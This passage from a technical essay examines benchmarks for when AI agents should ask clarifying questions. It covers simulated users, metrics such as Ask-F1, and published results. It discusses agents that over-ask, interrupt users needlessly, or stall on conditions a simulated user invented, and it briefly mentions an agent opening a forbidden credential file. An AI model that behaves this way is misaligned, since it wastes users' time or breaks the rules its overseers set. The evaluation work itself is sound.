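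The next test would keep all the tools and change only the data that creates the gap. In the school task, the designer could delete the composite_rating column, which would leave one obvious choice for the overall rating. If agents still ask about the rating just as often, their questions probably don't come from finding the two columns. If they ask only when both columns are present, discovering the gap prompts the question. Unlike Scale AI's experiment, this test leaves the agent able to do the task.

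Finally, the designer could check what the agent knew when it asked or guessed. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a computer in response to a user's first-person view, includes such a review of the 78 successful runs out of 112 on tasks designed to test clarification. The reviewers read everything the agent had received up to the step where it selected the item it kept. They then recorded whether a reply had settled which item the user meant, the agent's own observations had settled it, at least two items were still possible, or the record was unclear.

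An agent that succeeds while two items are still possible has made a lucky guess, even if the final result is perfect. The same review of each gap in the school task would show whether an agent that used the summary rating had asked about it, found evidence for it or just picked it. It would also show whether an agent that asked about overcrowding had searched the notes first.

These tests would take 3,588 runs per model for HiL-Bench's 598 database blockers, with three runs that include the relevant detail and three that omit it for each blocker. A designer could test a random sample first and check the rest only if many of the sampled gaps turn out to be visible in the request.

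### Gaps that the agent should settle alone

An agent may find something unclear halfway through a task and then find the answer in the next file, so a gap that appears only during the work doesn't necessarily give it a good reason to ask. A gap can appear before or during the work, and either the agent or the user may be the one who can settle it, which gives four cases.

| | The environment settles it | Only a person can settle it |
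|---|---|---|
| Visible in the request | The request refers to a reporting policy without explaining it. The agent should open the policy. | The request asks for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric. The agent should ask before starting. |
| Found during the work | The table has two enrollment columns, and the policy specifies October. The agent should follow the policy. | The table has two rating columns, and nothing identifies the overall rating. The agent should ask once it has checked the notes. |

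HiL-Bench's registered gaps all belong in the right-hand column, which favors an agent that treats every unclear detail as a reason to ask.

Trinh and colleagues saw signs of this when they changed the instructions for Claude Code. The original instructions let the agent skip a question if it could settle the matter from the codebase. A stricter version required it to ask even when the code implied an answer, and its pass@3 rose by 22%. (This is probably a relative increase, since they describe a rise from 0.073 to 0.533 as 630%, so the absolute gain may be small.)

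The stricter rule helps when the code can't contain the real answer, but in ordinary work it would produce needless questions. The clarification prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* has the opposite rule, which is not to ask about data that the tools can retrieve. A benchmark with gaps only in the right-hand column can't show why that rule is useful.

Gaps that the environment can settle may also be much more common than gaps that only the user can settle. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) analyzed 19,022 step-level events in τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools while talking to a user. Of the missing information, 89.1% concerned the world, such as whether something was available, and 10.9% concerned the user. The proportions could be very different in another benchmark, and counting by step may give less weight to a single preference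 that affects the whole task. But the results suggest that an agent that asks the user whenever it is unsure will often ask about things it should check in the environment instead.

A designer doesn't have to copy these proportions. It matters more that the two kinds of gap look alike when the agent first encounters them. In the school task, the two enrollment columns present the same problem as the two rating columns until the agent reads the policy. An agent that asks about both hasn't checked well enough, and one that asks about neither has guessed the rating.

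The designer can make the comparison stricter by moving one sentence to create a second version of the task. In this version, the policy specifies which rating to use but no longer which enrollment count. An agent with good judgment would ask about enrollment and not the rating, while an agent that had merely learned that questions about ratings earn points would still ask about the rating. The second version therefore gives the agent an opportunity to ask a needless question, though how to score that question is a separate problem.

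## Who answers the agent's questions

In ordinary work, an agent that needs to know which rating column to use before it can go on can ask whoever set the task. In a benchmark, an agent that asked about each of HiL-Bench's 1,131 blockers once in each of three runs would ask 3,393 questions, and someone would have to answer them all again for the next model. The answers would also vary with the person and the day, so two agents could get different scores for asking the same question.

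Many benchmarks use a simulated user, usually a language model, to answer the agent's questions in place of a person. An agent can ask a good question and still fail because the simulated user misunderstands it, withholds the answer or makes one up.

### Looking up a stored answer

In HiL-Bench, the ask_human tool passes each question to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The model only compares the question with the registry, which holds a description of each blocker and several sample questions an agent might ask about it. If the agent's question targets a blocker, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues use a version of the model that never changes, so that the same question should get the same verdict over time.

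The benchmark has rules for questions that only partly fit a blocker. In the invented school task, for example, "overcrowded" means above 115% of capacity. The tool rejects a question like "How should I filter the schools?" as too broad, because it names a topic but no particular gap. The tool should accept "Does overcrowded mean above 100%?" even though it doesn't ask for the cutoff directly, because a helpful person would probably reply with the right number.

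If the agent asks about two blockers at once, the tool answers only the one that the question targets most directly. The agent has to notice that the other is still unanswered and ask again. This keeps the count of resolved blockers accurate, but it penalizes agents for batching their questions, even though many users would prefer them to.

To check the matching, two people independently labeled agents' questions as relevant or irrelevant to each blocker, and a third settled their disagreements. Against these labels, the model had a precision of 97% and a recall of 91%, meaning that about 3% of the questions it accepted didn't target the blocker, and it rejected about 9% of the questions that did. Trinh and colleagues don't report how many questions they used. If 100 of them were relevant, the true recall could plausibly be between about 84% and 95%.

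Even a low rejection rate for good questions can have a large effect, because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass a task. For example, an agent might ask one good question about each of four blockers. If the tool accepts each question with probability 0.91, independently of the others, it accepts all four 0.91⁴ ≈ 69% of the time. In the other 31% of runs, the agent lacks an answer it needs despite having asked good questions.

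The agent can rephrase a rejected question. If it rephrases each one once, and the new wording has the same 9% chance of rejection, all four questions are eventually accepted (1 − 0.09²)⁴ = 97% of the time. But each rejected question still counts against the agent as irrelevant, and the new wording may be rejected for the same reason as the old one.

Trinh and colleagues say they set a higher target for precision than for recall because rejecting valid questions undermines the benchmark, while accepting invalid ones only modestly inflates scores. But that is a reason to set the higher target for recall, which falls when the tool rejects valid questions. If recall on a task is below 80%, they add sample questions to the registry until it exceeds 85%. At exactly 85%, if an agent asked four valid questions, the tool would accept all of them only 52% of the time.

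An agent in the full-information condition never uses the tool, so the drop in pass rate when agents have to ask questions includes the tool's errors as well as the agent's. The tool's errors are probably the smaller part. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the database blockers. If the tool wrongly rejected 9% of the model's valid questions and the model never rephrased them, the model asked a valid question about roughly 67% of the blockers and failed to do so for the other third.

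### What "irrelevant question" can mean

An agent that gets the reply "irrelevant question" can't tell whether its question was too broad, the answer is in a file it hasn't opened, or the tool failed to recognize a valid question.

The agent may also ask about a real gap that the annotator overlooked. Suppose some schools in the database closed mid-year, and the request doesn't say whether to list them. A careful analyst might well ask, but the tool will label the question irrelevant if the registry has no entry for closed schools. The agent may then conclude that the choice doesn't matter, and in this benchmark it would often be right, because the reference answer reflects only the gaps the annotator knew about.

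A person would say "check the reporting policy" or "good point, leave those out". A designer can't easily build such replies into a fixed registry, but can read the rejected questions after the first few models have run. Those would show which valid questions the tool missed and which gaps nobody had registered.

### A simulated user who knows the whole task

A registry also requires a list of gaps. Ambig-SWE's vague summaries leave out most of a GitHub issue, so an answerer for such tasks must read the original issue to find what the agent asks about.

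LHAW's simulated user is a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, that receives the original request, the shortened version that the agent saw and the removed pieces of information. Pu and colleagues instruct it to play a user who had a task in mind but didn't fully specify it. The agent asks it questions through a tool called ask_user. According to the paper, the simulated user answers only questions about the removed information and tells the agent to use its best judgment on everything else.

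The published prompts differ a little from this description. The general prompt tells the model to find the exact values missing from the shortened request and to answer concisely. It doesn't mention the agent's judgment, though it has a slot for additional instructions. The prompt for the MCP-Atlas tasks is stricter. The simulated user may state only what is written in the original request and may not use common sense to fill in the rest. If the answer isn't in the request, it should say something like it isn't sure or can't remember.

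The replies "Use your best judgment" and "I can't remember" could lead an agent to act differently. With the first, the user permits the agent to choose, so a reasonable default is no longer a silent guess. After the second, an agent without that permission might search further, stop, or choose a value and state the assumption. A benchmark that mixes the two replies partly measures how agents respond to being told that nobody knows the answer.

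Going by their rules and prompts, the two answerers would handle questions about the school task roughly as follows.

| The agent's question | HiL-Bench's tool | LHAW's simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| "At what percentage of capacity does a school count as overcrowded?" | The stored answer, above 115% | The same fact in its own words |
| "What counts as overcrowded, and which rating column should I use?" | One of the two answers | Both answers |
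| "Can you clarify the requirements?" | "irrelevant question" | Possibly everything that is missing |
| "Should I sort the list by name?" | "irrelevant question" | To use its best judgment, or that the user can't remember |

The third row shows a risk of letting a language model write the replies. With its general prompt, LHAW instructs the model to compare the two versions of the request and supply what is missing, so an agent that asks a vague question may get the complete answer without having identified any gap. To find out whether the agent noticed the problem, a designer would have to examine its question as well as whether it got the information.

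Pu and colleagues set the simulated user's temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.7 so that the wording of its replies would vary naturally. The same question can therefore get a clear answer in one run and an incomplete one in the next. They don't report how often the simulated user answers correctly, so readers can't tell how much of the variation between runs comes from the answers and how much from the agents.

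### Estimating the benefit without answering

AM-Bench doesn't answer the agent's questions, because Huang and colleagues wanted to compare 20 combinations of models and harnesses without the results depending on how one simulated user replies. The benchmark grades each run without giving a reply, so an agent that asks and waits will usually fail.

To estimate what a reply would have been worth, they use the runs in which the same model, in the same harness, did the same task with complete instructions. For each run on a task with a gap, they calculate

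estimated result = (1 − C) × J + C × F

J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if the agent asked for clarification at least once and 0 otherwise. F is the success rate of the three matching full-information runs. The estimated result is J for a run without a question and F for a run with one. The estimated gain is the average difference between the estimated and actual results.

Suppose 40% of runs ask a question. These runs succeed 10% of the time, and the matching full-information runs succeed 70% of the time. The estimated gain is

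0.4 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.24

or 24 percentage points. The other 60% of runs contribute nothing, because the formula leaves their results unchanged. If half of them succeeded, overall success would rise from 34% to 58%.

The table gives the average results for all 20 combinations, which succeeded 76.5% of the time with complete instructions. A run succeeds if the agent finishes the work and breaks none of the original task's rules.

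| What is unclear | Observed success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints, missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The gain of 3.2 points in the last row depends on how many runs asked a question, as well as on how much the answers helped. No run succeeded without an answer, so the gain is the share of runs that asked multiplied by their matched success rate. If that rate was close to the average of 76.5%, only about 4% of the runs asked anything. The low figure therefore doesn't show that answers about constraints are worth little. It measures the benefit of the questions that agents actually asked, which can be small even when a good question would have saved the task.

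The formula generously assumes that the answer restores everything in the complete version and that the agent then does as well as if it had known everything from the start. A run counts as asking if the agent requests any information relevant to the task, so a question about a minor detail earns the same credit as one about the crucial gap. For example, the version of the sales-report task with missing context leaves out both the authoritative data source and the interface for submitting the report, but an agent that asks only about the source gets credit for knowing both. Requests for permission also count, even though permission to open a file doesn't tell the agent what the user wants.

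The agent may also ask late, after it has built a lot of work on a guess. Gulati and colleagues measured the effect of a late answer directly by supplying the missing fact at a fixed point in the run, whereas the agent in the matched runs always had the fact from the first step.

LHAW's results give some idea of how far a real exchange can fall short. On the MCP-Atlas tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 97% of its runs. Its pass@3 was 42% without the simulated user, 74% with it, and 100% with complete instructions. If every run that asked a question had been scored as though it had complete instructions, its pass@3 would have been close to 100%. Some of the gap between 74% and 100% arises because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.2 had passed at least once in three runs with complete instructions. This guaranteed its score of 100%, which would probably fall a little in new runs.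 Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that an agent that asks a question often fails to get or use everything that was missing.

The estimate is therefore better as a rough guide to where answers might help than as a prediction of how agents would do with a real user. Once the full-information runs exist, calculating it takes almost no extra work, and a simulated user's errors can't affect it.

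### When the answer is wrong

In HiL-Bench and LHAW, the answerer always has the right value for a gap that the designer created. Users can be mistaken about what they want or what is available, and simulated users with more freedom make such mistakes too. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents on 74 tasks, such as booking a stay or comparing products. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6-terra played 44 people. For each task, it rewrote the original instruction in the words of four of them, for example an older adult or a busy manager, and stayed in character while answering up to five questions from the agent.

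In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. The site had data for 2024, but all four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, and all four runs failed. When the agent worked from the original instruction, it didn't ask about the year, and it passed.

In this task, the agents asked a sensible question and failed because of the answer. Scoring only the finished work would therefore make asking look like a mistake. A very good agent might have noticed that the site had nothing for 2025, told the user and asked again. Recognizing a bad answer is a useful skill, but it is different from knowing when to ask, and a designer who wants to test for it should plant the wrong answer on purpose.

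The cause was probably the instructions for the simulated users. They had a checklist of what would satisfy them, taken from the original task. If the agent asked about something the checklist didn't settle, they were to answer the way their character plausibly would. Agents asked 609 questions in the main experiment, and 78% of the answers added details that were absent from the task. Most of these were harmless, but 9% of the answers conflicted with the task. Runs with a conflicting answer had an average score of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for other runs with questions. (This comparison doesn't show how much harm the answers did, since agents tended to ask more on harder tasks.)

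An experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives better evidence, because it changed only whether the agent had to ask. Li and colleagues required the agent to ask at least one question before acting, even when the request was already complete. It passed 17 of the 36 tasks that involved taking an action on a site, compared with 21 under the original instructions. Five tasks went from pass to fail and one from fail to pass. In all five that went from pass to fail, the simulated user had added a condition that wasn't in the instruction, such as a year that didn't match the site's data or a request to confirm by message before hiring someone. The agent followed the added condition and never submitted anything.

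With so few tasks, the drop could be partly chance, but the five failures share a clear explanation. The agents did what the user told them, and the automatic check compared the result with an instruction the user had just changed.

LHAW's prompt for MCP-Atlas forbids the simulated user to invent anything. This makes the grading sound, but it leaves the user with no preferences beyond the written task. Real people do have other preferences, which they often think of only when asked. To account for these, a designer has to grade the work against what the user said during the run instead of the original instruction, which is much harder to automate.

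The possibility of a wrong answer also changes when an agent should ask. The ask-or-guess rule compares the expected loss from guessing, (1 − p) × L, with the cost of a question, c. Let w be the chance that the answer is wrong and that the agent follows it anyway. Asking then costs c + w × L, so the agent should ask when

(1 − p − w) × L > c

If an agent has a 70% chance of guessing right, a wrong guess or a wrong answer from the user wastes an hour, and asking takes ten minutes, then asking is worthwhile only if the user's answer has less than about a 13% chance of being wrong. An agent that knows its user is often mistaken about something, such as which data the company holds, should check the data itself, even if asking would be quicker.

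### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users behave differently from people even when their answers are correct. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhou, Sun and others, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, that replaced the simulated users in the benchmark τ-bench with 451 people. The simulated users were more verbose and polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start.

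Each of these differences could affect a test of when agents ask. A user who gives more information at the start leaves the agent less to ask about. A verbose user may volunteer a fact the agent didn't ask for, which makes a weak question look useful. A polite simulated user will answer the tenth question as patiently as the first, when a busy person may have stopped reading, and this hides the harm of asking too many questions. Agents that do well with simulated users may therefore do worse with people, but we can't tell how much worse by comparing how the two groups talk.

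The difference may also be larger for some people than others. Li and colleagues cite another 2026 paper, *Lost in Simulation* by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and others, as evidence that simulated users can misjudge how well agents serve speakers of some dialects.

Giving the simulated user a detailed character has a limited effect. Each character in PersonaCUABench has a profile of 37 attributes, such as age, income and patience. A language model checked what the characters wrote for 11 aspects of their profiles, and on average only 15% of these came through clearly. In 11% of the runs, the character contradicted its profile. About half of the contradictions came from expert characters who were supposed to want every detail but asked for a brief answer.

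The simulated users also rated the agents' work from 1 to 5, and Li and colleagues compared these ratings with those of two human annotators. Each annotator gave the same rating as the simulated user about 37% of the time and was within one point of it just under 80% of the time. The annotators judged each conversation from outside and were told not to look at the original task, which the simulated user knew. This difference in information may explain some of the disagreement. Even if the ratings had agreed, that would not have shown that the simulated users or the annotators rated as real users would.

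A designer can test an answering program more directly by collecting questions that agents asked during real runs, giving them to people who know the task, and comparing their answers with the program's. With 200 valid questions, a measured acceptance rate of 91% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The people should also be free to say that they don't know, that they would have to check, or that the question has changed what they want, because a registry has no entry for any of these replies.

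## Scoring the questions

A benchmark that can answer an agent's questions also needs a way to score their quality. HiL-Bench scores questions by comparing them with its registered blockers.

### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

Scale AI starts with two proportions:

question precision = questions that target a blocker / all questions asked

blocker recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Over-asking lowers precision, and under-asking lowers recall. An agent can easily do well on one of them by neglecting the other. If it asks a single safe question, its precision is 100%. If it asks about everything it sees, its recall approaches 100%. Ask-F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value:

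Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In Scale AI's example, an agent working on a task with five blockers asks 50 questions and resolves four of the blockers. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 4/50 = 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88 = 14.5%. The ordinary average of its precision and recall is 44%.

When each relevant question resolves a different blocker, the formula simplifies to

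Ask-F1 = 2 × blockers resolved / (questions + blockers)

which gives 8/55 in the example. Published results fit this assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 asked an average of 4.5 questions per database task, and 54.3% of them were relevant, which makes about 2.4 relevant questions. It also resolved about 2.4 of the four blockers in an average task.

The assumption would fail if an agent repeated its questions. Scale AI's definition of precision counts a second question about a resolved blocker as relevant, so an agent could raise its precision by repeating a good question. A designer can prevent this by giving credit only for the first question about each blocker.

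### Two agents with the same score

Suppose a task has four blockers. One agent asks two questions, both relevant, so it has 100% precision and 50% recall. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.67. Another agent asks eight questions, four of which are relevant and cover every blocker. It has 50% precision and 100% recall, and its Ask-F1 is also 2 × 4 / (8 + 4) = 0.67.

Only the eight-question agent can pass the task. The two-question agent has to guess twice, and HiL-Bench selects blockers that agents can't guess.

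The scores are equal because of how the formula treats mistakes. It can also be written as

Ask-F1 = 2 × resolved / (2 × resolved + missed blockers + wasted questions)

For a given number of resolved blockers, a missed blocker lowers the score as much as a wasted question. Users would rarely weigh the two equally. If each question takes ten minutes and a failed task wastes an hour, the two-question agent takes up 20 + 60 = 80 minutes of the user's time, and the eight-question agent also takes up 80. If a failed task wastes three hours, the two-question agent takes up 200 minutes, while the eight-question agent still takes up 80. If a failed task wastes half an hour, the two-question agent takes up only 50.

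Under this formula, another question raises the expected Ask-F1 if its chance of resolving a new blocker is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.67, the agent should ask any question with a better than one-in-three chance. At 0.20, a chance just above one in ten is enough. An agent that is scoring badly therefore has more reason to try speculative questions, even though they take up just as much of the user's time. The ask-or-guess rule does not depend on the agent's record so far.

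A designer who knows how much worse a missed blocker is can use a weighted version:

weighted score = (1 + w) × resolved / ((1 + w) × resolved + w × missed + wasted)

Here w is the number of wasted questions that are as bad as one missed blocker, and w = 1 gives Ask-F1. This is an F-beta score with β² = w. If w is 4, the two-question agent scores 10/18 = 0.56 and the eight-question agent scores 20/24 = 0.83.

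### Resolving every gap in a task

Even the weighted score treats each blocker separately, although a HiL-Bench task requires resolving all of them. Scale AI also calculates precision and recall across each half of the benchmark, which hides how the resolved blockers are distributed among tasks.

Suppose there are 100 tasks with four blockers each. An agent that resolves all four blockers on 50 tasks and none on the others has a recall of 50%, and so does an agent that resolves two blockers on every task. The first agent could pass 50 tasks, while the second would pass none. A benchmark should therefore also report the share of tasks on which the agent resolves every blocker.

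*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this share as clarification coverage. (The first author is Jiatan Huang, not the Kaiyu Huang of AM-Bench.) CLEAT is a method for training agents to ask questions that improve their results. On AskMind, a set of questions with missing information, the trained agent answered 48.4% correctly but resolved every required point on only 34.9%. So at least 13.5% of its answers were right even though a required point was unresolved. The agent may have guessed correctly, or the unresolved point may not have affected the answer.

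Wasted questions can also make Ask-F1 diverge from the pass rate. On Scale AI's leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 both have a pass@3 of about 20%, but Gemini's Ask-F1 is 43% and GLM's is 30%. Scale AI attributes this to GLM asking fewer questions and being better at using the answers to complete tasks.

The published precision and recall suggest a different explanation. GLM's precision is 23% and its recall is 42%, compared with 39% and 48% for Gemini. With an average of 3.77 blockers per task, this implies that GLM asked about seven questions per task and Gemini fewer than five. If GLM had matched Gemini's precision without resolving any more blockers, its Ask-F1 would have been 40%. Most of the difference in Ask-F1 therefore comes from GLM's irrelevant questions, which would annoy a user but don't prevent the agent from passing.

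Precision doesn't show what was wrong with a wasted question. Pu and colleagues had a language model label the questions that agents asked in LHAW. The labels cover problems such as being vague, repeating an earlier question, asking for something the request already states, and asking for something the agent could have found by exploring. These labels would help a developer decide what to fix, but some depend on taste. The labeling model found a quality problem in 97% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked something. The most common problem across models was combining several questions in one, which many users would welcome.

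### When nothing is missing

The largest omission in Ask-F1 is that it doesn't measure whether an agent would refrain from asking questions when a task has no blockers. Every HiL-Bench task has blockers, so always looking for something to ask is a sound policy on that benchmark.

Ask-F1 is undefined for a complete task because there are no blockers, which makes recall zero divided by zero. Pooling complete tasks with the others can still give a high score to an agent that asks many needless questions. Suppose an agent asks exactly the four needed questions on each of 100 tasks with four blockers, and two needless questions on each of 100 complete tasks. Its pooled Ask-F1 is 800/(600 + 400) = 0.80, although it interrupted the user on every complete task.

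The remedy is to include control tasks and separately score the decision to ask. The table shows two invented agents, each tested on 100 tasks with a gap and 100 control tasks.

| | Frequent asker | Selective asker |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, agent asks | 90 | 80 |
| Gap, agent doesn't ask | 10 | 20 |
| No gap, agent asks | 70 | 10 |
| No gap, agent doesn't ask | 30 | 90 |
| Correct decisions | 60% | 85% |

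A benchmark made only of tasks with gaps would prefer the frequent asker, by 90 to 80. The control tasks reverse this result.

The difference grows if most requests are complete. Suppose one request in ten has a gap. Out of 1,000 requests, the frequent asker would interrupt the user on 90 with a gap and 630 without, so only 12.5% of its interruptions would be justified. The selective asker would interrupt on 80 with a gap and 90 without, so 47% would be justified.

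In the CLEAT study, Huang and colleagues use IN3, a set of instructions labeled as complete or incomplete, to measure how often an agent correctly decides whether to ask for clarification. If the agent asks before answering, they count that as judging the instruction incomplete. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, decided correctly on 65.7% of the instructions before CLEAT training and 84.0% after.

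Decision accuracy is more informative than the share of incomplete instructions on which the agent asks, a separate measure on which an agent that asked about everything would score 100%. But decision accuracy depends on the mix of instructions. If 80% of a test's instructions were incomplete, an agent that always asked would be right 80% of the time without judging whether any instruction was incomplete. It is safer to report the ask rates on complete and incomplete instructions separately.

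An agent can also be right to ask but ask an unhelpful question. Huang and colleagues therefore measure the share of missing details the agent obtains before it answers, giving more weight to important ones. The CLEAT-trained agent scored 67.6% on this measure.

LHAW's benign variants, which agents passed in trial runs without asking questions, allow a similar comparison for longer tasks. Pu and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on TheAgentCompany's office tasks with four prompting strategies. With CodeAct, the default, the agent acts by writing code. With ReAct, it reasons before each action; with Reflexion, it reviews its own work; and with Plan & Execute, it writes a plan first. The table gives the share of runs in which GPT-5.2 asked a question.

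| Strategy | Outcome-critical variants | Benign variants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAct | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| ReAct | 68% | 61% | 7 points |
| Reflexion | 68% | 55% | 13 points |
| Plan & Execute | 77% | 88% | −11 points |

On the outcome-critical variants, the agent asked more often with Plan & Execute than with any other strategy. But with Plan & Execute it asked even more often on the benign variants, where its pass@3 was 100% when it couldn't ask. Averaged over the two classes, it made the right decision about 45% of the time. CodeAct reached 58%, which isn't much better than the 50% of an agent that always asks.

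These rates are uncertain. With only 15 benign variants and three runs of each, several of the differences could be noise. The paper also gives two overall ask rates, 73% and 87%, for what appears to be the same CodeAct experiment. The prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing, which encourages the agent to ask questions whatever the request. The benign requests also lack some information, so asking about it may be reasonable. The original, complete requests would better test whether an agent can refrain from asking questions when nothing is missing.

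### Gain per question

Pu and colleagues also try to measure how much an agent gets out of each question. They take the improvement in the agent's score when it can ask questions and divide that by the number it asked.

One experiment varied what the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. The score is the average share of checkpoints passed in 300 runs on MCP-Atlas. Without the question tool, it was 39.3%. The last two columns are calculated from the published gains and question counts.

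| What the prompt added about the user | Questions | Gain in points | Gain / all questions | Gain / questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 | 0.125 | 38 |
| Waiting in a live session to answer | 266 | 25.6 | 0.096 | 29 |
| Doing other work, but available | 241 | 23.8 | 0.099 | 30 |
| A busy executive, to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 | 0.135 | 40 |

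The fourth column matches the paper's values to within 0.01, which shows that Pu and colleagues divided the gain by the total number of questions in the experiment. Their measure therefore depends on the size of the test set. If they had run every task twice as many times and the agent had behaved the same way, it would have asked 372 questions for the same gain of 23.3 points, and the gain per question would have fallen from 0.125 to 0.063.

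Dividing by the average number of questions per run avoids this problem. With nothing added to the prompt, the agent asked 186/300 = 0.62 questions per run, so the gain was 23.3/0.62 = 38 points for each question per run.

The corrected figure is an average, so it favors agents that ask only their most valuable questions. The busy-executive prompt has the highest gain per question but the lowest total gain. A developer choosing between prompts needs to know how much the additional questions help. Removing the note about the executive added 62 questions and 6.6 points, or about 32 points for each extra question per run. Telling the agent that the user was waiting added another 80 questions but only 2.3 points, or about 9 points for each extra question per run, so those questions may not have been worth the interruption.

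The measure also counts every change in the score as an effect of the questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash almost never asked, yet its checkpoint score was 7.0 points higher when it had the question tool, a difference that must have come from chance or from the changed prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its runs and gained 4.9 points, which gave it the benchmark's highest gain per question by this score. Since Gemini gained more with almost no questions, Claude's questions may have had little to do with its gain.

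### Putting a price on mistakes

A benchmark can avoid the fixed weights of Ask-F1 by stating how bad each kind of mistake is. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, do this with 400 invented episodes, such as a patient's message or a call to a nurse. In each episode, the agent must answer, ask for clarification, decline, or escalate the case to a human. They score its escalations as

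utility = (correct escalations + correct non-escalations − 5 × missed escalations − needless escalations) / episodes

Of the 320 test episodes, 100 require escalation. The table compares the model Qwen3.5-9B, prompted to watch for uncertainty, with the same model under rules that can override its decision when patterns in the text suggest a conflict, missing information or a medical danger. The counts follow from the published rates.

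| | Model alone | Model with override rules |
|---|---|---|
| Missed escalations | 32 | 24 |
| Needless escalations | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy over all four actions | 85.0% | 81.9% |
| Utility | 0.375 | 0.450 |

The rules raise utility even though they lower accuracy, because they prevent eight missed escalations but cause twelve needless ones. If both mistakes had a weight of 1, the model alone would score higher, at 0.775 compared with 0.750 with the rules. The rules are worthwhile only if a missed escalation counts more than twice as much as a needless one.

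Zheng and colleagues chose the weight of 5 before the experiment, as a preference rather than a measure of harm to patients. A single author, rather than clinicians, also made the reference decisions. The rules made no difference to this model's utility in the 274 test episodes where only one action is acceptable. The improvement therefore depends on how the benchmark treats the debatable cases.

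Their formula also doesn't penalize clarifying questions. If an agent asks for a detail it doesn't need, the formula counts this as a correct non-escalation. A benchmark about when to ask would need a separate penalty for each question.

With such a penalty, the choice between the frequent and the selective asker depends on how much worse it is to miss a gap than to ask a question. If each agent asks one question whenever it asks at all, the frequent asker uses 160 questions on the 200 tasks and the selective asker uses 90. The frequent asker misses 10 fewer gaps, so it is the better choice only if missing a gap is more than seven times as bad as asking a question. If one request in ten has a gap, the frequent asker needs 550 more questions than the selective asker per 1,000 requests to avoid the same 10 misses. Missing a gap would then have to be more than 55 times as bad as asking a question.

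No single ratio suits every product, so a benchmark should publish the underlying counts and the results at several ratios. Developers can then use the ratio that fits their product, such as a high one for payments and a low one for drafts that the user will read anyway. Zheng and colleagues tested ratios from 1:1 to 20:1.

### Finished work and broken rules

A missed gap can cause different kinds of damage, which a pass rate combines into one number. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues separate two of them. Completion means the agent produced the required result and carried out the required steps. Compliance means it broke none of the rules in the complete version of the task, including rules it didn't see. Success requires both.

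In one task, the agent has to set access permissions for a directory, check them and save a record. If it writes the record without making and checking the changes, it fails completion. If it opens a forbidden credential file, it fails compliance, even if the permissions end up correct.

Across AM-Bench, unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points compared with full instructions. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0 points. A benchmark that checked only the finished work would therefore miss most of the effect of unclear constraints. One that reported only success wouldn't show whether agents needed to ask what to produce or what they were allowed to do.

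Completion and compliance scores can both mislead without a record of the agent's questions. AM-Bench doesn't reply to questions, so an agent that stops to ask a necessary one usually fails completion. An agent that does nothing has perfect compliance. An evaluator should check whether an unfinished run contains a sensible question, and whether the agent asked it before taking any action that depended on the answer.

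### What a benchmark should report

The figures below would let readers judge both an agent's questions and its work. Each figure needs a margin of error and the number of tasks and runs used to calculate it.

| Figure | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Pass rates with full information, with gaps but no way to ask, and with gaps and someone to answer | How well the agent does the work itself, how often it gets past the gaps without help, and how much it recovers by asking |
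| Question precision and the share of gaps resolved, with Ask-F1 only as a summary | Whether the agent mainly wastes questions or misses gaps |
| Share of runs in which the agent resolves every gap, and the pass rate in those runs | Whether it asks enough to finish the task, and whether it uses the answers |
| Ask rates on tasks with gaps and on control tasks, separately | Whether it asks because something is missing or out of habit |
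| Questions per run, and the share that the agent could have answered by looking | How much of the user's time it takes, and how much of that it could have saved |
| Actions that depend on a missing fact and come before the question | Whether it asks before building on a guess |
| Completion and compliance | Whether missed gaps lead to unfinished work or broken rules |
| Total cost at several ratios between a missed gap and a question | Which agent suits which kind of work |
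| Pass^k alongside the average pass rate | Whether a user can rely on the agent every time |

A team that can't measure all of these could start by comparing the ask rates on tasks with gaps and on control tasks, which shows whether the agent distinguishes between them. The team doesn't need a simulated user for this if it stops each run at the first question.

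## What current agents do

On HiL-Bench, agents that complete most tasks with full information fail most of them when they have to ask for some of that information. The table gives Scale AI's results for four models and those it later added for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Success is pass@3, and every model ran in the same research harness, SWE-agent. A dash means there is no published full-information result.

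| Model | Success, full information | Success, asking | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
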